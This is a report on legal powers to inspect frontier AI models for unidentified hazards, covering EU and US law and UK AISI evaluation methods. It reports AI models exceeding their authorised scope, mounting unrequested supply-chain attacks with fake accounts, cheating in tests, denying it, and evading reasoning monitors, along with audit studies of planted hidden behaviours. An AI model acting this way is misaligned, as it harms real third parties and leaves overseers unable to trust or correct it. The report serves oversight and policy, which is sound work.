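# Legal powers to inspect AI systems for hazards not yet identified

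## What does it mean to inspect an AI system for a hazard nobody has identified?

An inspection power is legal authority to demand documents, question staff, enter premises, or examine and test a system. Regulators hold such powers over banks, airlines and nuclear plants. A regulator gets its powers from a law called an enabling statute, and its officials can lawfully demand only what that statute authorizes. In the 2020s researchers and legislators began to propose similar powers over the companies that train the most capable AI models, and the European Union has enacted one.

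Inspectors in older fields mostly know what they are looking for. A lift inspector checks the cable and the brakes because those parts have failed before. With AI models, legislators are partly worried about dangers that nobody has described yet. Whether a legislature can authorise officials in advance to look for such dangers, and how tightly the law would then bind those officials, depends on statutes and courts. It also depends on the meaning of "not yet identified", a phrase people use for quite different situations.

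### Hazards, risks and frontier models

A hazard is a source of possible harm, and risk is the likelihood of that harm taken together with its severity. For example, if a model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software, that ability is a hazard. The risk depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and how well hospitals have patched their systems. Nobody can estimate the risk until somebody has noticed the hazard. For inspection law, an unidentified hazard is one that neither the statute nor the regulator has named when the inspection begins. The company may already know about it, for instance if an engineer saw the behaviour in a log but told no one outside the company.

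A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and its developer is the company that trains it (the EU AI Act uses the word "provider"). *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models, meaning models that learn from broad data and adapt to many tasks, that "could" have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. The word "could" is deliberate, because many of the precautions the paper proposes come before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. The paper concedes that this definition is too imprecise for a regulator to use and suggests, as a first approximation, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training computation, which was perhaps more than any developer had used by then. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold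 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons why hazards in these models might escape notice. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular abilities can improve quite suddenly; the paper's examples are harmless ones, such as modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi. A general-purpose model might do well at so many tasks that nobody can test for all of them. After release, customers retrain the model on their own data, connect it to tools and find better ways of prompting it, and each of these can add abilities that the developer never measured. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use. Other researchers were disputing the claim about sudden improvements when the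 paper appeared, but hazards could escape notice even if every ability improved gradually, because someone would still have to think of measuring each one.

### The parts of an inspection power

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and uses it only internally, to write its own code, and a regulator wants to examine the model. Whether the examination is lawful depends on how the enabling statute handles several separate issues, and a power that looks broad on one issue can be narrow on another.

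An inspection power has to define who may be inspected. A threshold of computation is clear on paper, but to apply it the regulator has to learn that a model exists and how much computation went into it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a regulator's jurisdiction over a system depends on its training computation, capabilities and deployment status, yet the regulator cannot compel a company to disclose those facts until it has jurisdiction. An internal model, unlike a product on public sale, may leave no evidence that it exists.

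Officials may inspect an AI system to check compliance with a rule, or to investigate a danger whether or not anyone has broken a rule. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model either to assess the provider's compliance or to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The difference matters for unidentified hazards because no legislature writes a specific rule against a danger that nobody has described. A power to check compliance therefore covers such a danger only indirectly, through a general duty such as a duty to assess risks thoroughly.

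The trigger is the fact that must exist before officials may use the power. Advance inspection needs no prior incident or suspected breach, whereas investigation after an incident can begin only once there is harm, a reported incident or a suspected breach. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as MPs debated it in 2026, contained a clause of the second kind. It would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. Miller argues in an opinion piece, *Cyber security*, that this comes too late. He gives an example from his own company, HelmGuard, which rests on the company's account of its own systems. An AI agent there tried to fetch secrets from live systems, and the company's defences stopped it. Because there was no incident, the clause as he describes it would not have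 let the government gather information, although a regulator would want to know about such an attempt.

Inspectors can have different levels of access. An inspector might only send the model questions through an API, the channel that customers' software uses. Or the inspector might read the source code, copy the weights (the numbers set during training) or have the same access as the developer's staff. In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission claims the power to require any of these levels, though it must match the access to the objectives of the particular evaluation. Access through a customer API would be no use for inspecting the internal coding model, which has no customers.

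Finally, inspection powers differ in what the regulator may do with the findings. Some only let officials report them, while others let officials demand changes, delay a release or fine the company. An official who finds a danger that breaks no rule may have little legal basis for acting. For instance, the Commission needs a prima facie (provisional) finding that the provider infringed the AI Act before it can order urgent interim measures.

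### Three situations behind one phrase

In the simplest case, the hazard is well known but nobody knows whether a particular model has it. For example, the ability to help a non-expert design and make a biological weapon is on nearly every list of AI dangers, including the one Anderljung and colleagues drew up in 2023. An inspector can write the test before arriving and can say what result would count as bad. The result may still be a surprise, particularly if the ability appeared suddenly between one model and the next.

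In other cases, the kind of harm is familiar but the route to it is unknown. The 2023 list also included computer intrusion and evasion of human control. According to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, it emerged in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. People usually picture AI-assisted intrusion as a criminal asking a released model for help, but this model was still in training, so a regulator that examined only finished products would have missed it. Researchers had warned about loss of control for years, so it is debatable how unknown this route was, but an inspector would not know from a general warning to examine the network connections of a training run.

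Finally, there may be kinds of harm that nobody has thought of. A true example is impossible, because naming the harm removes it from the class. The closest substitute is a past discovery that nobody had a category for beforehand, and Anderljung and colleagues mention one. Years after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, a user who was not a regulator found that a single odd string of characters made the model malfunction in a way nobody had documented. A malfunction is not yet a harm, but probably no test plan written at the time of release would have covered this one.

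These situations are easy to confuse in an argument. Much of the evidence that models surprise their developers concerns known abilities that appeared earlier or more strongly than expected. That evidence is a good reason to let officials test every frontier model for dangers already on the list, without waiting for suspicion, but it gives much weaker support to a mandate to look for any hazard at all.

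The boundaries also depend on the wording of the statute. The term "biological weapons" doesn't cover an attack on the electricity grid, but "severe harm to public safety" covers almost any catastrophe. Under the broader wording, almost any catastrophe is a known kind of harm with an unknown route, and very few kinds of harm remain that nobody has thought of. A legislature can therefore shrink the problem by describing harm more generally, although a more general description rules out less.

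### Stating a purpose before knowing what there is to find

Inspecting for an unidentified hazard creates a legal problem, because legislators must state in the statute what a power is for, and the inspector does not yet know what there is to find. The regulator needs the stated purpose to know where its authority stops, the company needs it to judge whether a demand is lawful, and a court needs it to settle disputes between them.

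The EU rules show that this problem affects individual requests for access as well as the statute. Under Article 92, a request for access to a model must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons. An official who wants to know whether a model will give working instructions for making a pathogen can easily meet these requirements, and the purpose determines the access needed, such as a set number of queries with the safeguards on and with them off. An official who wants to find out whether the model has some dangerous property that nobody has considered can also state a purpose, but any document, experiment or member of staff might be relevant to it. If the official narrows the purpose to make the request defensible, the hazard may lie outside it, but if the purpose stays wide, the requirement to state one no longer protects the company much.

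In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues for supervision, meaning continuing oversight by officials with wide access to information and discretion in using it. His model is bank supervisors, who read internal documents, interview employees at every level and change their focus as they learn, so the law doesn't have to specify every danger in advance. He acknowledges objections, including that wide discretion is in tension with the rule of law and can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions, and that the scope of supervision tends to grow. In response, he proposes defining the scope clearly, starting with the companies that develop the most capable systems and concentrating on the most serious risks.

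That answer specifies who may be inspected and roughly how bad the danger must be, but leaves open what the danger is. The position is coherent, but Wills bases it on an analogy with banking, aviation, nuclear power and similar fields, without showing how often supervisors there caught a danger that no one had foreseen. He also cannot settle by argument whether a court would regard "the most serious risks" as enough of a limit.

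### Why licensing and reporting are different

Under a licensing regime, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how such a regime might develop in stages. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, later submit a risk assessment with a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually perhaps need approval, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Once approval is required, the run does not go ahead unless the developer convinces the regulator. If the law provides only for inspection, without licensing, the developer carries on unless officials find something and have authority to act on it.

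Licensing does not by itself give officials access to the model. The regulator may decide from a file written by the developer, who can address only the hazards it has thought of. But a law can use licensing to secure access, as Wills's scheme would by forbidding training above a threshold of computation unless the developer submits to supervision. The MONITOR Act, an American bill, would require approval before release but rely on independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that the government licenses to assess how developers manage risk, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

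A duty to report depends even more on the developer. In California, large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These duties give officials information they would otherwise lack, but a company or whistleblower can report only what they have noticed and recognised as important. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes present oversight in general as mainly retrospective and dependent on information and analysis from the regulated firm. By contrast, an inspector can ask questions that the firm has not asked itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction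 within the AI Act, between authorities' passive receipt of information and their powers to investigate actively.

As of December 2026, the European Union has a power in force to inspect general-purpose models. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. The United States has bills and discussion drafts, but Congress has reached no clear consensus on them, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Meanwhile, the country relies on voluntary arrangements, which Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* notes include a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations. In Britain, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety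 and Security Bill* records that MPs counted the lack of statutory powers of access among ten critical weaknesses.

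## What would inspectors do to find an unknown hazard, and does it work?

UK AISI has no statutory powers, but its staff already do much of an inspector's work and publish their methods and results. In July 2026 they found a hazard they were not looking for while comparing two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that models try to break into. Seven models attempted the ranges over 122 runs. On 28 July staff detected "unusual data transfers" leaving the institute's systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. In 10 of the runs, an AI agent had gone onto the live internet and acted against real people and organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that the institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

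The worst of these was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target by corrupting software the target relies on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5, without being asked to, submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it.

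### How an open-ended examination proceeds

In an open-ended examination, the inspector starts from the model and the ways people use it, not from a chosen hazard and a score that would count as worrying, as in a test against a list. The inspector gives the model varied work, records what it does and reads the records for anything odd. The inspector then guesses what the oddity might be and builds a test to measure how often it happens. By that point the work looks much like a test from a list. UK AISI went through these stages after July, and by September it had a test for unrequested supply-chain attacks that it could run on any model. An inspector working this way will often have to make further demands of the developer that nobody could have drafted at the start, so a statute that allowed only one request for access, fixed in advance, would stop the examination partway through.

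What an inspector can do depends on their access to the system. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access to the model itself. With black-box access, an evaluator sends queries and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and white-box access makes the internals fully available. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, logs, documentation, the company's organisational records and versions of the model that don't refuse requests. Outside-the-box access is separate from the other levels, so a statute could grant access to a model's weights but not to any logs. In practice, outside evaluators mostly get black-box access, at the developer's discretion,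 and rarely more than a few weeks before launch.

### Questioning the model and setting it long tasks

The simplest method is exploratory testing. A specialist, such as a virologist or security researcher, questions the model, follows up on anything strange and changes approach as needed. Query access is enough for this, but the publicly sold version is poorly suited to it. Its safeguards can hide what the model can do, and query limits may leave too few answers for statistical analysis, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out. The statute therefore has to give inspectors access to a version with the safeguards off.

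In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much questioning can find, though an AI agent asked the questions instead of a human expert. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and then trained the models not to confess, which mostly worked. The agent investigated each model and made ten guesses at the behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool, which had a second model write many varied passages for the target to continue. Using this tool doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it does require sending the model raw text, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

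These rates probably overstate how well open-ended inspection works, because the agent knew there was one planted behaviour to find, and a real inspector would not know that. But the agent ran on a fairly small model with a short budget, so a stronger investigator might do better. The method also affected which behaviours the agent found. When it could also read transcripts from ready-made scenarios, its overall rate fell slightly, to 30.9%, but it recognised models that deferred too readily to users in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. It found a hidden concern for animal welfare less often, in 37 runs instead of 60. A statute or regulation that prescribed one method would therefore also determine which behaviours inspectors were likely to miss.

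Some behaviour shows up only when a model works towards a goal for hours, so testers also build long tasks in simulated environments. UK AISI's hardest is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it built with the American security firm SpecterOps. Earlier exercises often contain a weakness that the designers planted, but Zero Energy has none. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that UK AISI gave the models only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of OpenAI's most capable models, achieved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated environments.

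The result could overstate or understate the models' abilities. The network had no human defenders, UK AISI had switched off an important Windows protection for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models start from a better position than the designers intended. But the models might have done better with better tools or a larger budget. Inspectors can use this method without the model's weights or entry to premises, but they need a model without safeguards and a lot of running time. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). A few days of access before a launch might not be enough to run such a task several times and review what happened.

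### Reading the records

A long run leaves a record of commands, results and, where the developer provides it, the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before acting. Inspectors have to read this record because asking the model afterwards is unreliable. In its cyber evaluations, UK AISI studied cheating, which it defined as an out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to reach the goal. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports cheating attempts in 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The models often didn't admit it when asked, and UK AISI adds that they often didn't mention it in their chain of thought either. Inspectors can therefore find cheating in the log of actions that the chain of thought leaves out.

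Järviniemi and colleagues showed this gap between answers and behaviour more directly. They took the progress summary that Mythos 5 was using in the July transcript and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either questioned the model directly or let it continue in a simulation. As the evidence mounted, Mythos 5 answered more and more often that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every sample. Even when the team added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An examiner who relied on questions would have been reassured. The team needed unredacted transcripts and full chains of thought, and had to agree terms with Anthropic that let a small number of researchers see them.

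Old records can also reveal hazards that nobody noticed at the time. *AI Model Containment Failures Expose Cracks in Frontier Safety Testing* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past test runs and found three cases, dating back to April, in which Claude models had got into the live systems of real organisations. Two of the three organisations had not known. A regulator relying on complaints would have heard nothing from those two, and an inspector with access to the model but not the logs would have needed luck to reproduce the breaches.

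Chains of thought may become less useful to inspectors over time. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. OpenAI stresses the need for auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought. This makes records of a model's actions more valuable to an inspector than records of its reasoning.

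### The test of GPT-6 Astra

In September UK AISI used what it had learned from the July incident, and from similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, to test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. They used an automated process to write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. In every scenario, the model had a difficult cybersecurity exercise to solve, earlier attempts had failed, and someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Another model simulated the results of each command, so no action reached a real system.

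In 29.2% of runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack on software outside the exercise and got as far as trying to deliver malicious code. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5, which ran on fewer scenarios, never did. (The decimals come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).) The team chose scenarios likely to bring out the behaviour, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use. The figure may be too low even for those scenarios, since some runs ended while the model was still trying to create a fake account.

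The team's findings depended on its access. It had switched off the classifiers, the filters OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity, and thinks they would probably have stopped much of it. A customer using the public product might never have seen the behaviour, even though the model tended towards it. The raw chain of thought also showed how the attacks came about. In the ten scenarios that most often produced attacks, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It treated this reply as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. When the team added a line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, attacks in these scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This suggests a simple precaution to regulators, but also shows that it isn't enough.

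UK AISI could then run the same test on other companies' models. Järviniemi and colleagues report results for eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, Astra in 32% this time, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and the other four in 1% or fewer. A regulator with power over the whole industry could check every frontier model for a hazard found in one of them, whereas a developer has no right to examine its competitors' models.

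OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. In Astra's system card, the safety document released with the model, OpenAI describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. Both findings can be true, because ordinary coding work may rarely resemble a break-in exercise that has gone badly. But a regulator who had only the coding results would have concluded that Astra was the safer model in this respect.

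### Inside the model and inside the company

Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings. They read the numbers it computes as it processes text and look for patterns that correspond to concepts, or they alter the numbers and watch how the model's behaviour changes. This requires white-box access, either to a copy of the weights or to the developer's own machines. Inspectors who use the developer's machines may need a right to enter premises. In principle the method suits unidentified hazards, because it depends less on asking the right question.

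So far the results are mixed. In the *AuditBench* experiments, tools of this kind raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their hidden behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession. On harder targets they often made no difference or made the agent less successful, and none of them beat the best query-based tool. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes neglected a helpful tool or could not separate useful evidence from noise. A regulator with access to weights would gain little without staff skilled at reading them. Even so, excluding weights from inspection powers on this evidence would tie the law to the tools of early 2026.

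The case for inspecting training records is stronger. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that query-only audits of small open models never detected a planted loyalty to a politician unless the auditors knew whom it favoured. Even then, the audits detected it in at most 17% of attempts, whereas a check of the training data did detect it. Training records can also help explain why a model behaves as it does. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's training favoured finishing the task, but they lacked the training information needed to confirm this.

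Interviews can uncover things that nobody wrote down. An engineer might mention that a training run kept making odd network requests, or that the team dropped a test after a bad result. A power to demand documents wouldn't uncover these, so the statute has to let officials question individual employees, as bank supervisors do in Wills's model. Researchers have measured how well auditing tools work, but they don't seem to have done the same for interviews in AI companies, so the case for interviews rests mostly on experience in other industries.

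To review a model's internal use before release, an inspector would ask what it has been doing inside the company, what systems it can reach, what the company's monitoring has flagged and how staff responded. This requires deployment logs and monitoring alerts, and the inspector's authority has to begin before the model goes on sale. UK AISI has mostly approached this through simulation. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models, including a pre-release version of Claude, play a research assistant inside a frontier AI company, and looked for sabotage of safety research. UK AISI has also been testing whether frontier companies' internal monitors can be fooled. Neither method replaces the logs. When an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website during training, the evidence was in that training run's records, and a simulation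 would have exposed the behavior only if someone had thought to simulate that situation.

### What examinations miss

In April 2026 UK AISI described testing a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.7 for one behaviour, sabotage of safety research. In July, Anthropic reviewed its logs and found that Opus 4.7 had extracted a real organisation's credentials and got into that organisation's production database during a cyber evaluation. The sabotage tests could not have caught this because they did not cover break-ins. News Anyway says only that Anthropic's three incidents go back to April, so the break-in, though discovered late, may have happened before or after the release.

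No amount of testing proves that a hazard is absent. If a model ran 500 times without an attack, its true attack rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, using the common rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of independent runs. A popular model may run millions of times, so even a low rate could mean many attacks. The estimate also applies only to situations like those tested. Souly and colleagues targeted a single kind of behaviour in the Astra test, and consider it very unlikely that they found every relevant kind. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say whether the low attack rates of newer Anthropic models reflect better training.

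Inspections are also limited by the supply of skilled staff, which a broad inspection power would not by itself increase. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that UK AISI needed five months to design, build and secure the Zero Energy test, and that models solved it the first time it was used. Automation helps with some of this work. Software wrote the Astra scenarios and graded the runs, but researchers still had to check the grading and interpret the transcripts. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

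Examining a model can also cause the harm it is meant to detect. In July, an exercise run by UK AISI exposed real people to attack. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* quotes a statement in which the institute conceded that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. A statute that lets officials run models without safeguards would also have to bind those officials to containment rules.

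### What inspectors can expect to find

Inspection works fairly well when the hazard is known and the only question is whether a particular model has it. Zero Energy unambiguously separated GPT-5.6 Sol from the two Astra models. The inspector needs a model with its safeguards off, enough running time and a test hard enough to be informative. A model's success on the test is stronger evidence than its failure, because a model that fails might succeed with better tools or more computation.

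If the harm is familiar but the way an AI system could cause it is unknown, inspectors can expect to find some of the ways and miss others. UK AISI discovered unrequested supply-chain attacks because models were working on long tasks with internet access and somebody noticed the traffic. It could measure the behaviour properly only after that. For this kind of hazard, the statute has to let inspectors go beyond queries to obtain logs, unredacted reasoning and records of internal use, and to make further demands when they find something.

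None of these studies provides a success rate for finding harms that nobody has thought of. *AuditBench* comes closest, but Sheshadri and colleagues had thought of all 14 behaviours themselves and could check the agent's guesses against the right answer. An inspector facing a new kind of harm has no such answer and must recognise it as a harm when it appears in a transcript. More varied tasks and more people reading the records should improve the odds, though nobody can yet say by how much. Help Net Security quotes UK AISI's view that spotting failures which have not occurred in earlier models "remains an urgent and open technical question".

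## How far does an enabling statute limit what an inspector may look for?

In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the US Supreme Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers power on it. Unless a statute grants access, an official who suspects that a model is dangerous has no more right to the developer's records than a journalist has. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology's statute lets it set technical standards and encourage companies to follow them, but the Institute has no authority to enforce those standards or penalise anyone.

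A developer can use this rule to resist an inspection in two ways. It can argue that the Constitution does not allow Congress to delegate such an open-ended power, so the inspector cannot rely on the statute at all. Or it can accept that the statute is valid but argue that it does not grant this particular power. Broad wording strengthens the constitutional argument but usually weakens the argument about interpretation, because it covers more demands. American courts now make an exception to this for questions of great economic and political importance.

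### Whether Congress can grant so open a power

The Constitution vests all federal legislative power in Congress, and courts infer that Congress cannot transfer it. But every statute leaves some decisions to the officials who carry it out, so courts need a way to distinguish ordinary discretion from a transfer of legislative power. Since *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), they have asked whether Congress supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide the officials. The tariff law in that case let the President adjust import duties to offset differences between American and foreign production costs, and the Court thought this was enough guidance.

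Challengers almost never win under this test. The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes for lack of guidance, both in 1935. One let the President ban shipments of certain oil but gave no criterion for doing so. The other let him approve codes of conduct for entire trades, guided only by general aims such as rehabilitating the economy. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court upheld a power to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), by a closer vote, it upheld the Attorney General's power to decide how a registration law applied to sex offenders with older convictions. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting for three Justices, called for a stricter test. Justice Alito voted to uphold the law but said he would be willing to reconsider the Court's approach.

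The Supreme Court kept the lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. For the first quarter of 2022 it charged them 25.2% of the relevant revenue. The statute sets no cap or rate and tells the FCC only to collect a "sufficient" amount. The challengers argued that the statute needed a numerical limit, but the Court disagreed by six votes to three, reasoning that a cap of $5 trillion would restrain nobody and that a standard in words can restrain an agency tightly. It asked instead whether Congress had made clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority. Congress had done so here, because "sufficient" meant the FCC had to raise enough for the subsidies and no more,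 and it could subsidise only services that were widely used, affordable and essential.

The Court's point about numbers also applies to AI statutes. A computation threshold does not limit what an inspector may look for in the models above it.

The ruling also bears on hazards that nobody has identified. The statute describes the subsidised services as an "evolving level" that the FCC must revise as technology advances. The Supreme Court rejected the challengers' argument that this let the agency redefine its own programme, because the criteria stayed the same while the services that met them changed, and a definition such as a landline in every home would have become obsolete long ago. A legislature could similarly fix how serious a harm from AI must be and let the list of hazards change.

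The comparison is imperfect because the FCC's statute named the beneficiaries and set several criteria, all of which the Court treated as mandatory. A phrase like "serious risks to public safety" is much less specific. The Court also declined to consider two looser provisions, on "advanced" and "additional" services, because the challengers had made no specific argument about them.

A power to inspect frontier models for serious risks to public safety would probably survive a nondelegation challenge. Its wording resembles the standard upheld in *Whitman*, and courts demand less guidance when the power is narrower. This power is narrow because it covers reading records and running tests at a handful of companies, and imposes no new rules of conduct. Justice Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy* accepted that Congress may leave fact-finding to the executive, but only for facts on which a rule already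 made by Congress depends. An inspector looking for an unidentified hazard may be gathering facts for a rule that does not yet exist, so a developer could still object under his stricter test. The objection would be more serious if the regulator could also halt a training run because of what it found. "Serious risk" would then be a standard of conduct for the whole industry, and a court would expect Congress to have said more about what it means.

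Courts can also avoid the constitutional problem by reading the statute narrowly. In *Consumers' Research* the Supreme Court repeated its long-standing view that "public interest" in a regulatory statute takes its meaning from that statute's purposes and does not cover the general welfare. A judge uneasy about an open-ended inspection law is therefore more likely to confine it to the dangers Congress was evidently worried about than to strike it down. The practical risk for an inspector is that a court will read the law narrowly in a dispute over a single demand.

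### Private bodies that assist the regulator

Because skilled inspectors are scarce, a regulator might want private specialists to do much of the testing. A separate rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, limits how far government can hand its powers to private bodies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set hours and wages for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a replacement under which boards of coal companies proposed prices and a government agency approved, rejected or changed them.

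In *Consumers' Research* the private body was a non-profit company that estimates how much money the fund will need. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement because the company works under FCC rules and its figures have no effect until the FCC approves them. The challengers argued that the FCC rubber-stamped the estimates. The Court replied that it does not matter how often an agency disagrees with its adviser, as long as the advice cannot take effect without the agency's consent. It also rejected the theory that a broad grant of power to an agency and heavy reliance on a private body can be unlawful together even if each is lawful alone. A statute could therefore give a regulator a wide mandate over AI risks and let private laboratories run the tests, if officials made the decisions.

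The rule is less settled when private bodies investigate and enforce. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 gave a private corporation power to police American thoroughbred racing, demand records and search premises. According to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the law because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises the corporation and has final authority. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), another appeals court, held that *Consumers' Research* did not affect its own earlier decision against the law. *Off to the Races* (2026), by the law firm FBT Gibbons, explains that the court struck down the enforcement provision because the corporation exercised executive power without adequate federal oversight. The losing side in the Sixth Circuit has asked the Supreme Court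 to hear the case.

The independent verification organizations in some AI bills could fall on either side of this split. An organization that tests a model with the developer's consent and reports to an agency looks like the adviser in *Consumers' Research*. If the organization could itself compel a developer to hand over records and punish a refusal, the Fifth Circuit's objection would apply.

### Whether a particular statute grants the power

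Most disputes would be about what the statute means. A post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, suggests that the Supreme Court could leave the intelligible-principle test alone because it had already found other ways to restrain broad delegations. The Court refuses to defer to agencies about what statutes mean, and under its major-questions doctrine, agencies need clear authority for exceptionally important decisions.

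For forty years, under *Chevron* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute about monitoring fishing boats. Congress had allowed officials to require observers on the boats, but the statute did not clearly settle whether herring boats had to pay for them, and the lower court had deferred to the agency's view that they did. The Supreme Court held that judges must find the best reading themselves. So if an AI statute let officials demand "safety information" and they claimed that this included a copy of the model's weights, showing that their reading was reasonable would not be enough.

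Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. If the best reading of a statute is that Congress left a choice to the agency, the court enforces the limits of that choice and checks that the agency reasoned properly. A regulator would have real discretion over methods if a statute let it require the access it reasonably considers necessary to detect serious risks, but not if the statute merely failed to mention access to weights.

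The major-questions doctrine is more demanding. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on its authority to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants to justify moving electricity generation away from coal. That wording might have allowed this, but the Court said that an agency claiming such a consequential power must point to clear authorisation from Congress.

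In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court considered tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency statute letting him "regulate" imports. Six Justices held that the statute did not authorise tariffs, but only three of them relied on the major-questions doctrine. Those three cited the enormous economic stakes, the lack of any limit on the claimed power, and the absence of any earlier President's use of the statute for tariffs in its half-century. The other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, counts four opinions that embrace the doctrine, each in a different way. Lower courts therefore have no agreed account of how the doctrine works, even though it has plenty of support.

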